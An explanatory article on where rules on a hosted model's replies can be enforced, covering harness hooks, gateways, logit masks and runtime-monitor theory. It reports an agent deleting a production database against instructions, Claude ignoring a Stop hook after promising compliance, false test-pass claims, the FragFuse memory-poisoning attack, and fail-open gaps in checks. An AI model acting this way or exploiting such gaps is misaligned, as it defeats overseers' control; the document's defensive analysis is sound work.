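# Can plugins enforce rules on an AI model's responses, or can only the inference layer do it?

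## How a hosted model produces a reply, and where a check can sit

A large language model is a program that takes some text and continues it, one fragment at a time, until it stops. Companies have built such models into customer chats, coding tools and document systems, where they usually want the model to follow certain rules. Developers often hear that a plugin (add-on code) cannot enforce these rules and that only the inference layer (roughly, the place where the model runs) can. Judging that claim requires looking at where a check sits on the path between question and answer, because a check can work only with what passes through that point.

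The claim matters most for hosted models, which run on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Users reach a hosted model over a network and never have a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

### Four rules as test cases

Rules differ a good deal in what it takes to notice a breach. These four cover most of the range:

1. Never print a string shaped like a secret key.
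2. Always return JSON with given fields.
3. Never delete files without approval.
4. Never say that tests passed when no tests ran.

A secret key is a password for programs. Many keys have a known prefix and length, so a one-line pattern can spot them. JSON is a text format with named fields that other software reads, and one missing bracket anywhere in the reply breaks it. The deletion rule concerns an action, since writing about deleting a folder does no harm until a program carries out the deletion. The rule about tests is harder to check because the same statement, "All tests pass", can be true one day and false the next. A check therefore needs to know what happened on the machine as well as what the model wrote.

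Suppose a developer asks a coding tool to clear out the old build folder, run the tests, and report the outcome as JSON. A configuration file in the project contains a secret key. All four rules apply in this case.

### From the keyboard to the provider

The developer's words go first to the harness, the application around a model that builds its prompts, shows its text and runs its tool calls. In Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding tool, for example, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Other definitions are wider. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes even the settings that control how the model selects words. The narrower definition is more useful because the wide one, read literally, also covers the provider's server software,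 which turns the question of which layer can enforce a rule into a dispute over what "harness" means.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the steps one harness follows. The harness first sets up a list of tools and a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that precede the user's words. It then assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, and sorts the output. Final answers go to the user, while tool calls, which are the model's structured requests for a program to do something, go to the code that runs them.

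One part of that system prompt holds "behavioral rules", and a developer could write all four test rules there. But a rule in a prompt is only a request, which the model may not follow. A check is code, or a second model, that examines what passes through and can stop or change it.

Checks get into a harness through hooks, which are points where a program calls outside code and may let that code change or stop what happens next. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 such points in Claude Code. One fires when the user submits a prompt, before the model processes it. Another fires just before a tool call runs, and another while the text of the reply appears on the screen. Anthropic calls hooks deterministic because they fire at fixed points and not at the model's discretion. However, the check itself may be unreliable, because a hook can run either a shell script or a prompt to another language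 model, which can make mistakes like any other model.

A plugin is code added to a harness, gateway or server through an extension interface, without changing the program itself. In Claude Code, a plugin is an installable package that can include hooks. What a plugin can do therefore depends on which hooks the host program offers and what each hook allows.

Some organisations add a gateway, a server that passes requests and replies between the application and the model's provider. Kindo's *Messages API streaming* describes one that relays Anthropic's stream of events verbatim, so that software written for Anthropic's interface works with it unchanged. A gateway receives the request as the harness composed it, including the system prompt. It handles only text or data close to text (messages, field names, settings, attached files) and cannot access the developer's disk.

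The provider may run an input check on a request before the model reads it. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a version in which a business customer registers its own security server. Anthropic sends the conversation to that server and waits, five seconds by default, for it to allow or deny the request. If the server denies the request, Anthropic blocks it from reaching the model. This check therefore acts before generation, the stage at which the model produces text.

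The security server gets the text of the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and any text Anthropic could extract from attachments. It doesn't get the system prompt or raw images, so it misses a secret key in a screenshot. The server might match simple patterns or run a guard model, a separate classifier that checks whether a prompt or reply breaks a rule. If the server crashes or takes too long, the customer's setting determines whether the content is blocked (failing closed) or let through (failing open).

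### Inside the inference layer

The request now reaches the inference layer, which consists of the model's weights, the loop that generates tokens one at a time, and the server software that runs them. The large commercial providers keep their server software private, but vLLM, an inference server that does the same basic job, is open source. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through it.

The server first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Large vocabularies have more than 100,000 entries. A common word is often a single token, while a secret key tends to split into many because it is a string of random-looking characters.

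The model then reads the prompt in a stage called prefill. It processes the prompt's tokens together and computes long lists of numbers for each token at each layer. A check on the model's internals would have to read these numbers, which are called activations or hidden states. The server caches some of the results. In a session with many rounds, the model can reuse that cache and process only the tokens added in the latest round, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains.

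From the hidden state at the last position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 0.5 the leading token's share rises to 87%.

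The server draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to score candidates for the next one. Generation ends when the model produces an end token, the reply reaches its length limit, or the output contains a stop string, which is a phrase specified in the request. When a stop string appears, vLLM cuts the text at that phrase. The loop therefore already includes a text check, but only for exact phrases.

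"One token at a time" is a slight simplification. In speculative decoding, a method that uses less compute proposes several tokens ahead and the large model verifies them in a single pass, which can yield several tokens at once. Code that inspects the scores then has to handle a separate set for each proposed token.

A token mask is a rule that sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero after the model has scored the possible tokens and before one is drawn. In Gordic's toy example, the only permitted answers are "Positive" and "Negative". If every letter is a token, the mask allows only P or N at the first step, and only o after a P. A mask needs the scores of all possible next tokens before the draw, when those scores exist only inside the inference layer.

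Plugins can run in that location too. vLLM's *Plugin System* defines them as "user-registered code that vLLM executes", and vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* explains how to write code that receives and alters the raw scores at each step, without changing vLLM's own source. Its worked example masks every token except one. The server loads such code when it starts and cannot load more while it is running.

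Plugin code can also access the activations. Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin*, a community guide, includes sample code that overrides the internal method where hidden states become scores, though such a patch may break with the next version of the server. The guide also describes FlashHead, a plugin that replaces this scoring stage to make generation faster. FlashHead enforces no rule, but it shows that software can be both a plugin and part of the inference layer, since the first term describes how code is attached and the second describes where it runs. On a hosted model, though, the provider decides what code its servers load.

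### Out to the screen, or on to a tool

The server turns each new token back into text, which makes it possible to stream the reply, so the user can read the start while the model is still producing the rest (*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, 2026). Streaming is optional, and by default OpenAI generates the entire output and sends it in one response (OpenAI, *Streaming responses*).

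The provider may run an output check on the text before sending it, and a gateway or harness may run one further along. Such a check acts before delivery, meaning before anyone receives the text, only if something holds the text back until it passes, either as a whole reply or piece by piece. OpenAI warns that partial text is harder to moderate. Developers can ask OpenAI for moderation scores along with a reply, but the scores arrive only once the full output exists. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *New feature* says the scores are meant to help developers decide whether to show the content, so the application must do any blocking.

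Streaming can also split text in the middle of a word. In a sample from Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a place name inside a tool call reaches the harness as "San", " Francisc" and "o, CA". A secret key can arrive the same way, in fragments that do not individually look like a key.

Much of the data a server produces while generating a reply never leaves it. vLLM can return token probabilities with a reply, but by then the tokens have already been chosen, and an ordinary reply doesn't include activations. Anthropic also offers settings that summarize or omit the model's step-by-step reasoning, so a check in the harness may have less text to read than the model wrote.

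If the output contains a tool call, the harness can check the action before it is carried out. Anthropic's documentation gives an example that fits the deletion rule. The model outputs a call to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The hook for tool calls fires, a filter recognises an `rm` command, and a short script finds `rm -rf` and returns "deny". Claude Code then blocks the command and sends the model the reason. For `rm file.txt`, the same script returns no decision, and the tool's ordinary permission procedure applies. Claude Code can also use a guard model for such reviews. In its "auto mode", a classifier reviews proposed actions without receiving the results of earlier tool calls, so hostile text on a web page cannot manipulate it directly.

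Some tools run at the provider instead. When Anthropic's web search is on, the query and its results appear in the same stream as the reply. The harness receives only a record of the search, so a hook there cannot stop it. Anthropic's inference hooks can optionally send tool calls to the customer's security server before any of them runs, although calls to some of Anthropic's own tools may be left out.

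After a tool runs, its result joins the conversation and the path starts again from the harness. This cycle repeats until the task is done, as Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes, so the developer's single request about the build folder may need a dozen passes. The harness runs the commands, so it can record whether the tests started and how they ended, which matters a lot for the rule about tests. The inference layer gets those facts only as text in the next prompt. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary code to compare the agent's claims with the real state, instead of trusting the model's word.

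The table lists the places for a check in the order in which a request and its reply pass them.

| Place | When a check there runs | What it can read |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Harness, on the prompt | Before generation | The user's text; files and records on the machine |
| Gateway | Before generation, and again on the reply | Requests and replies as text; some token probabilities if the server attaches them |
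| Provider's input check | Before generation | The conversation as text |
| Generation loop | At each step, before the draw | Scores for every possible next token; the tokens so far |
| Inside the model's computation | While the model reads and generates | Activations |
| Provider's output check | After generation, in whole or in part | The generated text |
| Harness, at display | As the text arrives | The text that the provider sent, whole or in pieces |
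| Harness, on a tool call | Before effect | The tool's name and arguments; records of earlier commands |

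## What "before the response" and "enforcement" mean

Most of the places in that table lie outside the inference layer, and code in several of them can stop text or actions. People who say that plugins can't enforce rules often know this. Their objection is that such code acts too late. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. To enforce a rule on a response, a check has to act before the response exists.
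2. A plugin acts only on the prompt, when there is no response to check, or on finished text, when the response already exists.
3. Only the inference layer acts while the model is producing the text.
4. So only the inference layer can enforce the rule.

The argument has no canonical source. It is a common view among practitioners, who usually state only parts of it. In *Claude Code Stop Hooks as Behavioral Gates*, the pseudonymous developer hexisteme (2026) wrote that hooks can't intervene during generation, but also called them "hard constraints", so he would presumably reject the conclusion. *What Claude Code hooks can and cannot enforce*, a guide maintained by an autonomous AI agent, rates hooks as reliable for blocking tool calls in an ordinary session and useless for anything outside them.

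*Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, comes closer to stating the conclusion. A user whose rules Claude kept breaking suspected a problem in the model's training that Cursor and Anthropic would have to resolve together. He relied partly on Claude's own statement that its training kept overriding his constraints. That is weak evidence, because a model describes its own workings the same way it produces any other text.

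### Generated, delivered or acted upon

The argument is unclear about whether "before the response" means before the model generates the response, before someone receives it, or before a program acts on it.

If "exists" means that the model has generated the text, and "plugin" means code outside the inference layer, the argument largely holds. Code in a harness or gateway receives either a prompt with no reply yet or text that the model has already written. It can block the prompt, as a customer's server can through Anthropic's inference hooks. But this prevents a bad reply only by preventing any reply, and it gives no control over the wording of replies to the prompts that get through.

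If "exists" means that someone has received the text, the argument fails, because a gateway can hold back a finished reply before it is delivered. If "exists" means that a program has acted on the text, the argument fails even more plainly, as the blocked `rm -rf` command showed. Even if a plugin can't shape the text as the model writes it, it may still be able to keep a key off the screen or stop a folder from being deleted.

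Which meaning matters depends on where the harm would occur. A leaked key does harm when the wrong person reads it, broken JSON does harm when another program tries to parse it, and a false report about the tests does harm when the developer believes it. Like the deletion, each of these harms occurs after the server has drawn the tokens that cause it. The provider might also store a reply containing the key. In the build-folder example, though, the key came from a configuration file, so if it appears in the reply, the harness has most likely already sent it to the provider in the prompt.

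There are still good reasons to control a reply during generation. Discarding a finished reply wastes time and money. Each word a model generates also depends on the words before it, so a bad opening can spoil the rest. hexisteme complains that a hook can stop a model from completing a bad path but not from starting down it. These reasons concern time, cost and quality, and don't affect whether a forbidden reply reaches anyone.

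Generation and delivery are easy to confuse. Anthropic lists Claude Code's Stop hook as firing when Claude finishes responding, and lists a separate hook that fires while the text is being displayed. The user may therefore have read the first version by the time the Stop hook rejects it. This conflicts with hexisteme's account, in which the Stop hook runs after the model has generated a reply but before the user sees it, so the user sees only the corrected version.

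### Asking and refusing

The word "enforce" is as confusing as "before". Kong's *Enforce responsible AI behavior using the AI Prompt Decorator plugin* describes a gateway plugin that puts a set of instructions in front of every request, and it says these instructions enforce responsible behavior. The processor in F5's *Prompt enforcement* also only shapes the prompt. If plugins could do no more than this, the sceptics would be right that they can't enforce rules on a model's responses.

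An instruction in a prompt only influences the reply. It shifts the scores of possible next tokens, which can make a forbidden reply very unlikely but can't rule it out. Enforcement requires a component separate from the model that can block the reply.

A little arithmetic shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that the model breaks a rule in a given reply, and *m* the probability that the check misses a breach when there is one. Then

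$$P(\text{a breach gets through}) = p \times m$$

If a rule exists only in the prompt, nothing checks the reply, so *m* is 1 and breaches get through at rate *p*. A pattern that matches every string shaped like a key brings *m* to 0, whatever *p* is. For a guard model, *m* is somewhere between 0 and 1. If the model breaks the rule in 10% of replies and the guard misses 5% of those breaches, 0.5% of replies break the rule and get through. An attacker can beat these average rates by searching for breaches that the guard misses.

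*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) draws a similar distinction, placing mechanisms on a scale from soft to hard. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, while soft ones rely on machine-learning models and offer none. Baracaldo calls putting a rule in the prompt and hoping the model follows it "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of her examples, the prompt for a model that passes work to other models tells it never to share personal data. Only the model that is supposed to obey this rule could enforce it. She also cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access control on the database could have blocked the command.

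Baracaldo criticises relying on such a prompt alone for a rule that a deterministic mechanism could enforce. She doesn't object to the prompt as guidance, and she accepts soft mechanisms where nothing better exists. Nobody has a deterministic test for sycophancy (a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear), for example, so a rule against it has to rely on imperfect methods.

Her scale combines whether anything besides the model can refuse with how reliably it judges, but the claim about plugins needs to keep these two questions separate. A guard model can refuse, but it sits at the soft end of her scale because it makes mistakes. For example, Baracaldo reports on FragFuse, an attack that cuts a forbidden instruction into chunks and hides them among harmless material in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts and three protective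 systems that use language models to judge what an agent may do. Enforcement requires the power to refuse, but that power achieves little if the judgement behind it is easy to fool.

A mechanism isn't hard just because it works in the inference layer, either. Companies train models on written rules, which changes the weights, and Baracaldo counts this as a way of narrowing the gap that no method has so far closed. Training, like prompting, only influences the response, though it happens earlier.

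Her model for hard enforcement, however, looks very much like a plugin system. The Linux operating system has hooks at security-critical points in its core, and a security module plugs into them. When a program attempts something sensitive, Linux calls the module and blocks the attempt if the module denies it. Security engineers call the part that intercepts the attempt the policy enforcement point and the part that decides whether to allow it the policy decision point. In a harness, the hook is the enforcement point and the plugin supplies the decision. The plugin's refusal is binding only because the host program acts on it.

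Anthropic makes much the same distinction for Claude Code. In its documentation, it describes users' standing instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and it advises users to write a hook if they want to block an action regardless of what Claude decides.

A single hook can both enforce a rule and add text for the model to read, which confuses people. In the forum post *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*, a developer had set up a Stop hook that told Claude to run tests before it finished. Claude defended its earlier work instead, admitted this when challenged, promised to follow the hook, and ignored it again a few turns later. A Stop hook can refuse to let the turn end, but the message that comes with the refusal is text that the model may disregard like any other instruction.

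Some hooks also let violations through by design. The scripts in hexisteme's note reject an offending reply once but accept it if the model repeats it word for word, since otherwise the cycle of rejection and retry could continue forever. That is sensible for his rules, which concern habits such as handing decisions back to the user, but it would be useless for keeping a secret key out of a reply.

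### How often models follow instructions

Measurements from 2026 show that models don't always do what their prompts tell them, and that how often they fail varies greatly from rule to rule. That is why it matters whether a system only asks a model to follow a rule or refuses output that breaks it.

Models become less likely to follow every rule as the number of rules grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and asked for a short essay on a harmless topic. Most of the rules required or banned particular words, and a program could check every rule. By 80 rules, the share of replies that followed all of them had fallen to zero for all five models, whichever of four formats was used for the list.

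A model can be fairly good at following each rule and still almost never follow all of them when there are many. If it follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of 10 rules in about 60% of replies (0.95<sup>10</sup>) and all of 80 in under 2%. A developer with four rules is therefore in a much better position than one with eighty, but 95% is still a poor rate for a rule about secret keys.

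How well a prompt works also depends on the kind of rule. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that guided people through reflection exercises, and compared its behaviour with its system prompt. Rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, changed the agent's behaviour but didn't make it fully compliant. The agent followed rules about manner less well. The prompt told it to ask gently challenging follow-up questions, but it did so only 1.2% of the time, and over half the participants finished all four activities without being challenged once. Prompts therefore seem to work worst for the rules that code can't check, which are the ones people might hope to use prompts for. But the audit covered only one agent in one setting, and it doesn't establish whether a better prompt would have worked.

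Rules that a company publishes for its own models do not hold reliably either. *BMMS* (2026) tested models under pressure on the hard constraints in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, broke 41.5% of these rules at least once, and a newer OpenAI model broke 31.7%. Two models from other companies broke 22.0% and 23.2%. A rule counts as broken after a single violation, which is the right measure for a constraint meant to hold every time, but the share of individual replies that break a rule may be much lower. Newer models may well do better.

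*From Associations to Activations* (2026) offers a small example of code outside the model checking its answers, though the checks were only meant to produce clean data. In the study, eight models had to choose exactly two words from a list. On the first attempt, between 62.3% and 96.9% of answers followed the format, depending on the model. A script then rejected each faulty answer, restated the rules, and asked again, up to five times. After these retries, seven of the eight models reached between 96.3% and 99.0%. The eighth, an older model called Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, rose only from 81.8% to 86.8%.

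After six more tries, 13.2% of Mistral's answers were still faulty. If each attempt had failed independently with the same 18.2% chance, fewer than one answer in 100,000 would have remained faulty. The model evidently kept failing on the same items, and retrying those helped little.

The researchers then filtered out any answers that were still faulty. This filter was enforcement because it kept faulty answers out of the data however badly a model did, whereas the retries were influence that raised the number of usable answers. The filter removed about 1% to 4% of answers for most models and 13% for Mistral. It needed no access to any model's weights or scores.

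### What a monitor can enforce in theory

Long before language models, computer scientists asked which rules one program can enforce by monitoring another. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and can end the program before a forbidden step. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances.

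For a model's reply, let each step be the release of one piece of text. Schneider's result then says that a monitor which can only halt can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- **It judges each reply by itself.** Whether one reply is acceptable can't depend on what other replies say.
- **A breach is final.** Once a partial reply *u* breaks the rule, every continuation *uv* breaks it too. If *R* is the set of acceptable texts, then *u* ∉ *R* implies *uv* ∉ *R* for every *v*.
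- **A breach shows after finitely many steps.** Replies have a length limit, so this condition takes care of itself.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property. Informally, such a rule forbids some bad thing from ever happening, and any violation can be traced to the step where it occurred.

A rule such as "treat customers alike whatever their nationality" fails the first condition. No single reply can break it, because a breach is a difference between the reply one customer got and the reply another would have got. Schneider's example is a rule about what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour. A monitor that watches one reply at a time can't enforce such a rule exactly, even if the monitor is moved into the inference layer.

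The second condition implies that every beginning of an acceptable reply must itself be acceptable. A monitor can't let a forbidden beginning pass on the chance that the rest will correct it, because the rest doesn't exist yet and the program might stop at any moment.

A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property. For example, if a rule says that no user may wait more than ten seconds for an answer, a breach is final and easy to detect, but the monitor can't stop time to prevent it. Schneider therefore assumes that the monitor has enough control to stop the program, that it receives a correct and complete record of the relevant steps, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. A monitor can only observe text that is already on the screen, and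 a monitor in the harness can only observe a web search that runs at the provider.

None of these conditions involves weights, scores or servers. A plugin is a monitor in Schneider's sense if it receives each step before the step takes effect and the host doesn't carry out steps the plugin refuses. A component that only writes a log is not a monitor, even if it runs inside the inference layer.

Monitors can also keep track of past events. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", changes state when the program reads a file, and then blocks every attempt to send. The rule about tests works the same way. The monitor starts in the state "no tests run" and blocks any reply in which the model says the tests passed, until the test command has run and the state changes. This monitor belongs in the harness,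 which has the record of commands.

Schneider warned that such a monitor is only as reliable as its definition of a step. If a program can send a message in five ways and the monitor detects only four, the program can still break the rule. Defining the step is the hard part of enforcing the test rule, because a model can claim success in countless ways. A monitor can match "all tests pass" much more easily than "everything looks green now."

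In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a step without ending the program and can insert steps of its own. They required that its output always satisfy the rule, and that it leave unchanged any sequence that already satisfies the rule. The second requirement rules out a monitor that meets the first by blocking everything.

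An edit automaton with both powers can enforce any rule that judges one sequence at a time, provided that the sequences end and that doing nothing counts as acceptable. It suppresses each step and stores it. Whenever the steps so far form an acceptable sequence, it inserts the stored steps into the output. Any steps it still holds when the sequence ends are never released.

In Schneider's example of a shop, a halting monitor can stop a merchant who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the merchant deliver. A monitor that can withhold steps could hold the payment until the merchant delivers, so the merchant is never paid without delivering.

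Withholding doesn't suit the many programs that need the result of one step before they can take the next, such as a model that requests a tool call. A plain text reply is unusually easy to hold back, because the model doesn't wait for anyone to read the first sentence before it writes the second.

### Two rules worked through

The rule "never print the key" is a safety property because no later text can unprint a key. Suppose each key is "KEY-" followed by four characters, and the reply arrives in three pieces: "The password is KEY", "-7Q", and "2M, as set in the file." A halting monitor that reads each piece before the user does will release the first two and stop at the third, which would complete the key.

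The full key never appears, so the rule holds as written, but the screen now shows "KEY-7Q", which is half the secret. To prevent that, the monitor also has to hold back any ending that could be the start of a key until the next piece shows whether it is one. If the monitor reads each piece only after the user's screen has shown it, the whole key appears before the monitor can stop the response. So even for the easiest kind of rule, halting works only if it happens before delivery.

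Suppose a reply must end with a source line, such as "Source: test.log", but the model writes "The build folder is gone." and "All tests pass." and then stops. After each sentence, the source line could still come, so the breach is certain only when the model stops. By then, a user watching the stream has read everything. Halting the model sooner would also have produced a reply without a source line. So this rule is not a safety property, and no monitor that can only halt the model can enforce it. The rule about JSON has the same problem, because the first half of a valid JSON object isn't valid JSON.

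A monitor that can insert text could add "Source: none given" at the end of the stream. That would meet a rule about the form of the last line, but it would be unlikely to satisfy the person who wrote the rule.

Holding back the reply works better. A harness or gateway keeps the text until the model has finished, checks the last line, and releases the reply only if the source is there. If it isn't, the code can run the model again, and after a few failures it can send a fixed message that ends with its own source line. Every reply the user receives then follows the rule, whatever the model does. However, the user sees nothing until the model has finished, and someone who also promised an answer within ten seconds may have to send the fixed message quite often.

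## Plugins and hooks that act on the model's text

Code outside the model can hold back a reply only if the harness allows it. Premise 2 of the sceptics' argument, that plugins receive either a bare prompt or a reply that already exists, implies that no harness does. Claude Code's documentation is a good first check on this premise because it describes hooks at three stages: when a prompt arrives, while the reply appears on the screen, and when the reply is complete.

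### On the prompt

A script attached to the UserPromptSubmit hook receives each prompt before Claude does. It can block the prompt or add text beside it, but it can't replace it. If a user pastes a secret key into a message, the script can't remove the key and send the rest, so it has to reject the message and let the user rewrite it.

Blocking a prompt is enforcement, because the prompt never reaches Claude. But the blocked text can remain in the session's transcript and prompt history on the user's disk, so Anthropic warns that the hook doesn't keep secrets off disk. Blocking prompts also wouldn't protect the key in the build-folder example, because the developer doesn't type it. Claude comes across it later, when it reads the configuration file with a tool.

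A different hook, PostToolUse, covers that case. It runs after a tool has finished and can replace the tool's result, so a script could blank out the key before Claude reads it. This fails if the developer mentions the file in the prompt with an @ sign, because Claude Code then inserts the contents without a tool call. A permission rule that denies reading the file prevents the insertion.

By default, a UserPromptSubmit script that crashes or runs for more than 30 seconds lets the prompt through. A script blocks the prompt by ending with exit code 2. Exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use for failure, is usually treated as a harmless error, so the prompt still goes through. Since version 2.1.295, the `onFailure` setting can make a broken script block the prompt instead.

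A hook can reliably add text to the prompt, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow that text. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes a hook that repeats a project's conventions after Claude Code summarises a conversation that has grown too long, since the summary can lose details. Anthropic advises developers to phrase such text as facts about the project, because text that looks like a command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Claude may then show the text to the user instead of treating it as context.

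### While the reply appears

The MessageDisplay hook fits premise 2 least well because it runs while the model is still writing. Claude Code passes each batch of newly completed lines to the hook's script, holds them until the script returns, and then displays whatever text the script supplies in their place. Anthropic lists redacting API keys as one use of this hook.

Because the script receives whole lines, a key that fits on one line reaches it intact, however many pieces the server sends. Some secrets run over many lines, such as the private keys that servers use for encrypted connections. Each call includes a message identifier and a batch number, so a script could record that it has passed the opening line of such a key and blank everything until the closing line.

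The replacement changes only what appears on the screen. The transcript on disk and the conversation that Claude works from both keep the original text, and Claude Code's verbose mode still shows it. Since the key is still in Claude's history, Claude may later copy it into a file or a command. The hook also doesn't change tool results, so if Claude prints the configuration file, the key in that output stays visible.

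In Claude Code, the user usually also owns the disk, so display-only redaction protects mainly against onlookers, such as colleagues watching a shared screen.

MessageDisplay also fails open. If the script fails or takes longer than 10 seconds, Claude Code displays the original lines, and a script failure shows up only in the debug log. For this hook, exit code 2 also displays the original lines. `onFailure` doesn't prevent this, because it only makes a failure behave like exit code 2.

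This changes the earlier arithmetic. If *m* is the share of breaches that a working check misses and *f* is the share of calls in which the script fails, the real miss rate is

$$m' = m + (1 - m)f$$

If a pattern matches every key, *m* is 0 and *m'* equals *f*, so a script that times out once in a thousand calls will miss about one key in a thousand. The rate could be higher if the script fails more often on replies that contain keys, for example because very long lines in those replies slow it down.

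### After the reply is complete

The Stop hook runs a script when Claude finishes responding. The script receives the text of the final reply and can block the turn from ending and return a reason. Claude reads the reason and continues, which creates a correction loop.

After Stop hooks have made Claude continue eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block and ends the turn, so the last faulty reply stands. The user can raise this limit. The count restarts whenever Claude calls a tool, so Claude can continue for much longer than eight rounds if it reruns the tests between attempts. The hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the reply.

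In an interactive session, the correction appears after the first version instead of replacing it, contrary to hexisteme's account. Claude Code also labels the hook's intervention in the transcript as either a hook error or hook feedback, depending on how the script responds, though hexisteme calls the intervention invisible.

The main script in hexisteme's note also appears unable to block anything. It is meant to reject replies in which Claude makes at least two tool calls to gather information and then hands the decision back to the user. The script looks for the reply in a field called `messages`, which Anthropic doesn't list among the fields this hook receives. The line that counts tool calls also has a programming error, and when it crashes, the script uses a count of zero and lets the reply through. hexisteme may well run a different version from the published one. Still, the example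 shows how easy it is to miss a broken check that lets every reply through, because a session in which the model follows the rule also has no rejected replies.

`onFailure` has no effect on Stop hooks either. Anthropic explains that blocking would send Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run.

### When another program displays the reply

Claude Code can also run without its interactive screen, either as a single command or inside a developer's own program through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on the same agent. In these runs, MessageDisplay fires once after each message is complete and receives the full text. The script can then check the whole message, for example whether the JSON parses or whether the last line names a source, and substitute other text if the check fails. It still can't change the transcript or Claude's history, and the original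 text appears if the script breaks.

If a developer's own function in the SDK checks prompts through the UserPromptSubmit hook and times out, Claude Code blocks the prompt, because the function may be enforcing a policy. If a shell script on the same hook times out, Claude Code lets the prompt through by default.

In a programmatic run, the developer's code can also decide what its user sees and when. According to the documentation for GitHub's Copilot SDK, a similar toolkit for GitHub's coding agent, the developer's code subscribes to events from the session. One type of event carries each new chunk of the reply, and another carries the complete response for one call to the model. GitHub's sample code prints each chunk as soon as it arrives, but a developer can instead wait for the complete response and check it before printing it.

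That takes a few lines of ordinary code and no access to the model's weights or scores. The code isn't strictly a plugin, since the developer's program has become part of the harness. But it does what only the inference layer can do according to premise 3, if "before the response" means before anyone receives it. The developer has to remember that one request can involve many calls to the model, each of which may produce text.

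hexisteme's description can come true in such a program. If the program displays nothing until the Stop hook has accepted the reply, the user sees only the corrected version. What keeps the first version from the user is then the program's waiting, and the Stop hook only improves what the program eventually shows. The program also needs a final check of its own, because the session might have ended at the eight-round limit with a reply that still breaks the rule.

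### A harness whose plugins can cancel a reply

OpenClaw is a harness for agents that people talk to through messaging channels. Its plugins can cancel a reply before it is sent. OpenClaw's *Hook reference* sorts hooks by how the harness handles what a plugin returns. Some hooks only let a plugin observe, and OpenClaw ignores anything the plugin returns. One of these, `llm_output`, gives the plugin everything the model produced. Other hooks let a plugin modify or block what comes next.

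Three OpenClaw hooks matter most for replies. A plugin can use `before_agent_finalize` to read the final answer and ask the model for one more pass. It can use `message_sending` and `reply_payload_sending` to rewrite or cancel the outgoing message. According to OpenClaw's *Message and delivery hooks*, a later plugin can't reverse a cancellation made in `message_sending`.

Together these hooks can enforce the rule about source lines, which a halting monitor could not. One handler (the function that a plugin attaches to a hook) triggers another pass if the source is missing. If the second answer lacks it too, a handler for `message_sending` cancels the message or replaces it with a fixed text that meets the rule. If the model omits the source in 10% of answers, independently each time, the first handler reduces the failures to 1%, and the second keeps that 1% from the user. If the failures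 aren't independent, the second handler cancels or replaces more replies.

OpenClaw can also protect the stored transcript, which MessageDisplay can't do. Its `before_message_write` hook lets a plugin rewrite or block a message before OpenClaw saves it. The handler has to answer immediately, so it can match a pattern but can't consult a guard model on another server.

Unlike a Claude Code user, someone who writes to an OpenClaw agent from a messaging app normally has no access to the machine where the agent keeps its transcript. If a plugin removes a key from the outgoing message, that person doesn't get the key.

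Plugin authors have to work around weaknesses in the delivery hooks, the most serious of which is that they fail open. If a handler throws an error or takes more than 15 seconds, OpenClaw logs the problem, skips that handler, and can still send the message. OpenClaw recommends fail-closed hooks for policy requirements, but the hooks that fail closed by default cover only the start of a run, tool calls, and the installation of skills or plugins, not outgoing text.

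A careful plugin author can make up for most of this inside the handler. The code can catch its own errors and return "cancel". It can also cancel the message if a guard model hasn't returned a verdict within ten seconds, before OpenClaw's own time limit runs out. These measures don't help if the plugin fails to load.

A plugin's rewrite can also be lost when several plugins rewrite the same message. In `message_sending`, every handler receives the original text, and OpenClaw sends the last rewrite. Suppose one plugin replaces a key with "[removed]" and a second plugin then adds a signature. The second plugin started from the original text, so its version still contains the key, and OpenClaw sends that version. `reply_payload_sending` avoids this by passing each handler the latest version. Cancelling the message also avoids it.

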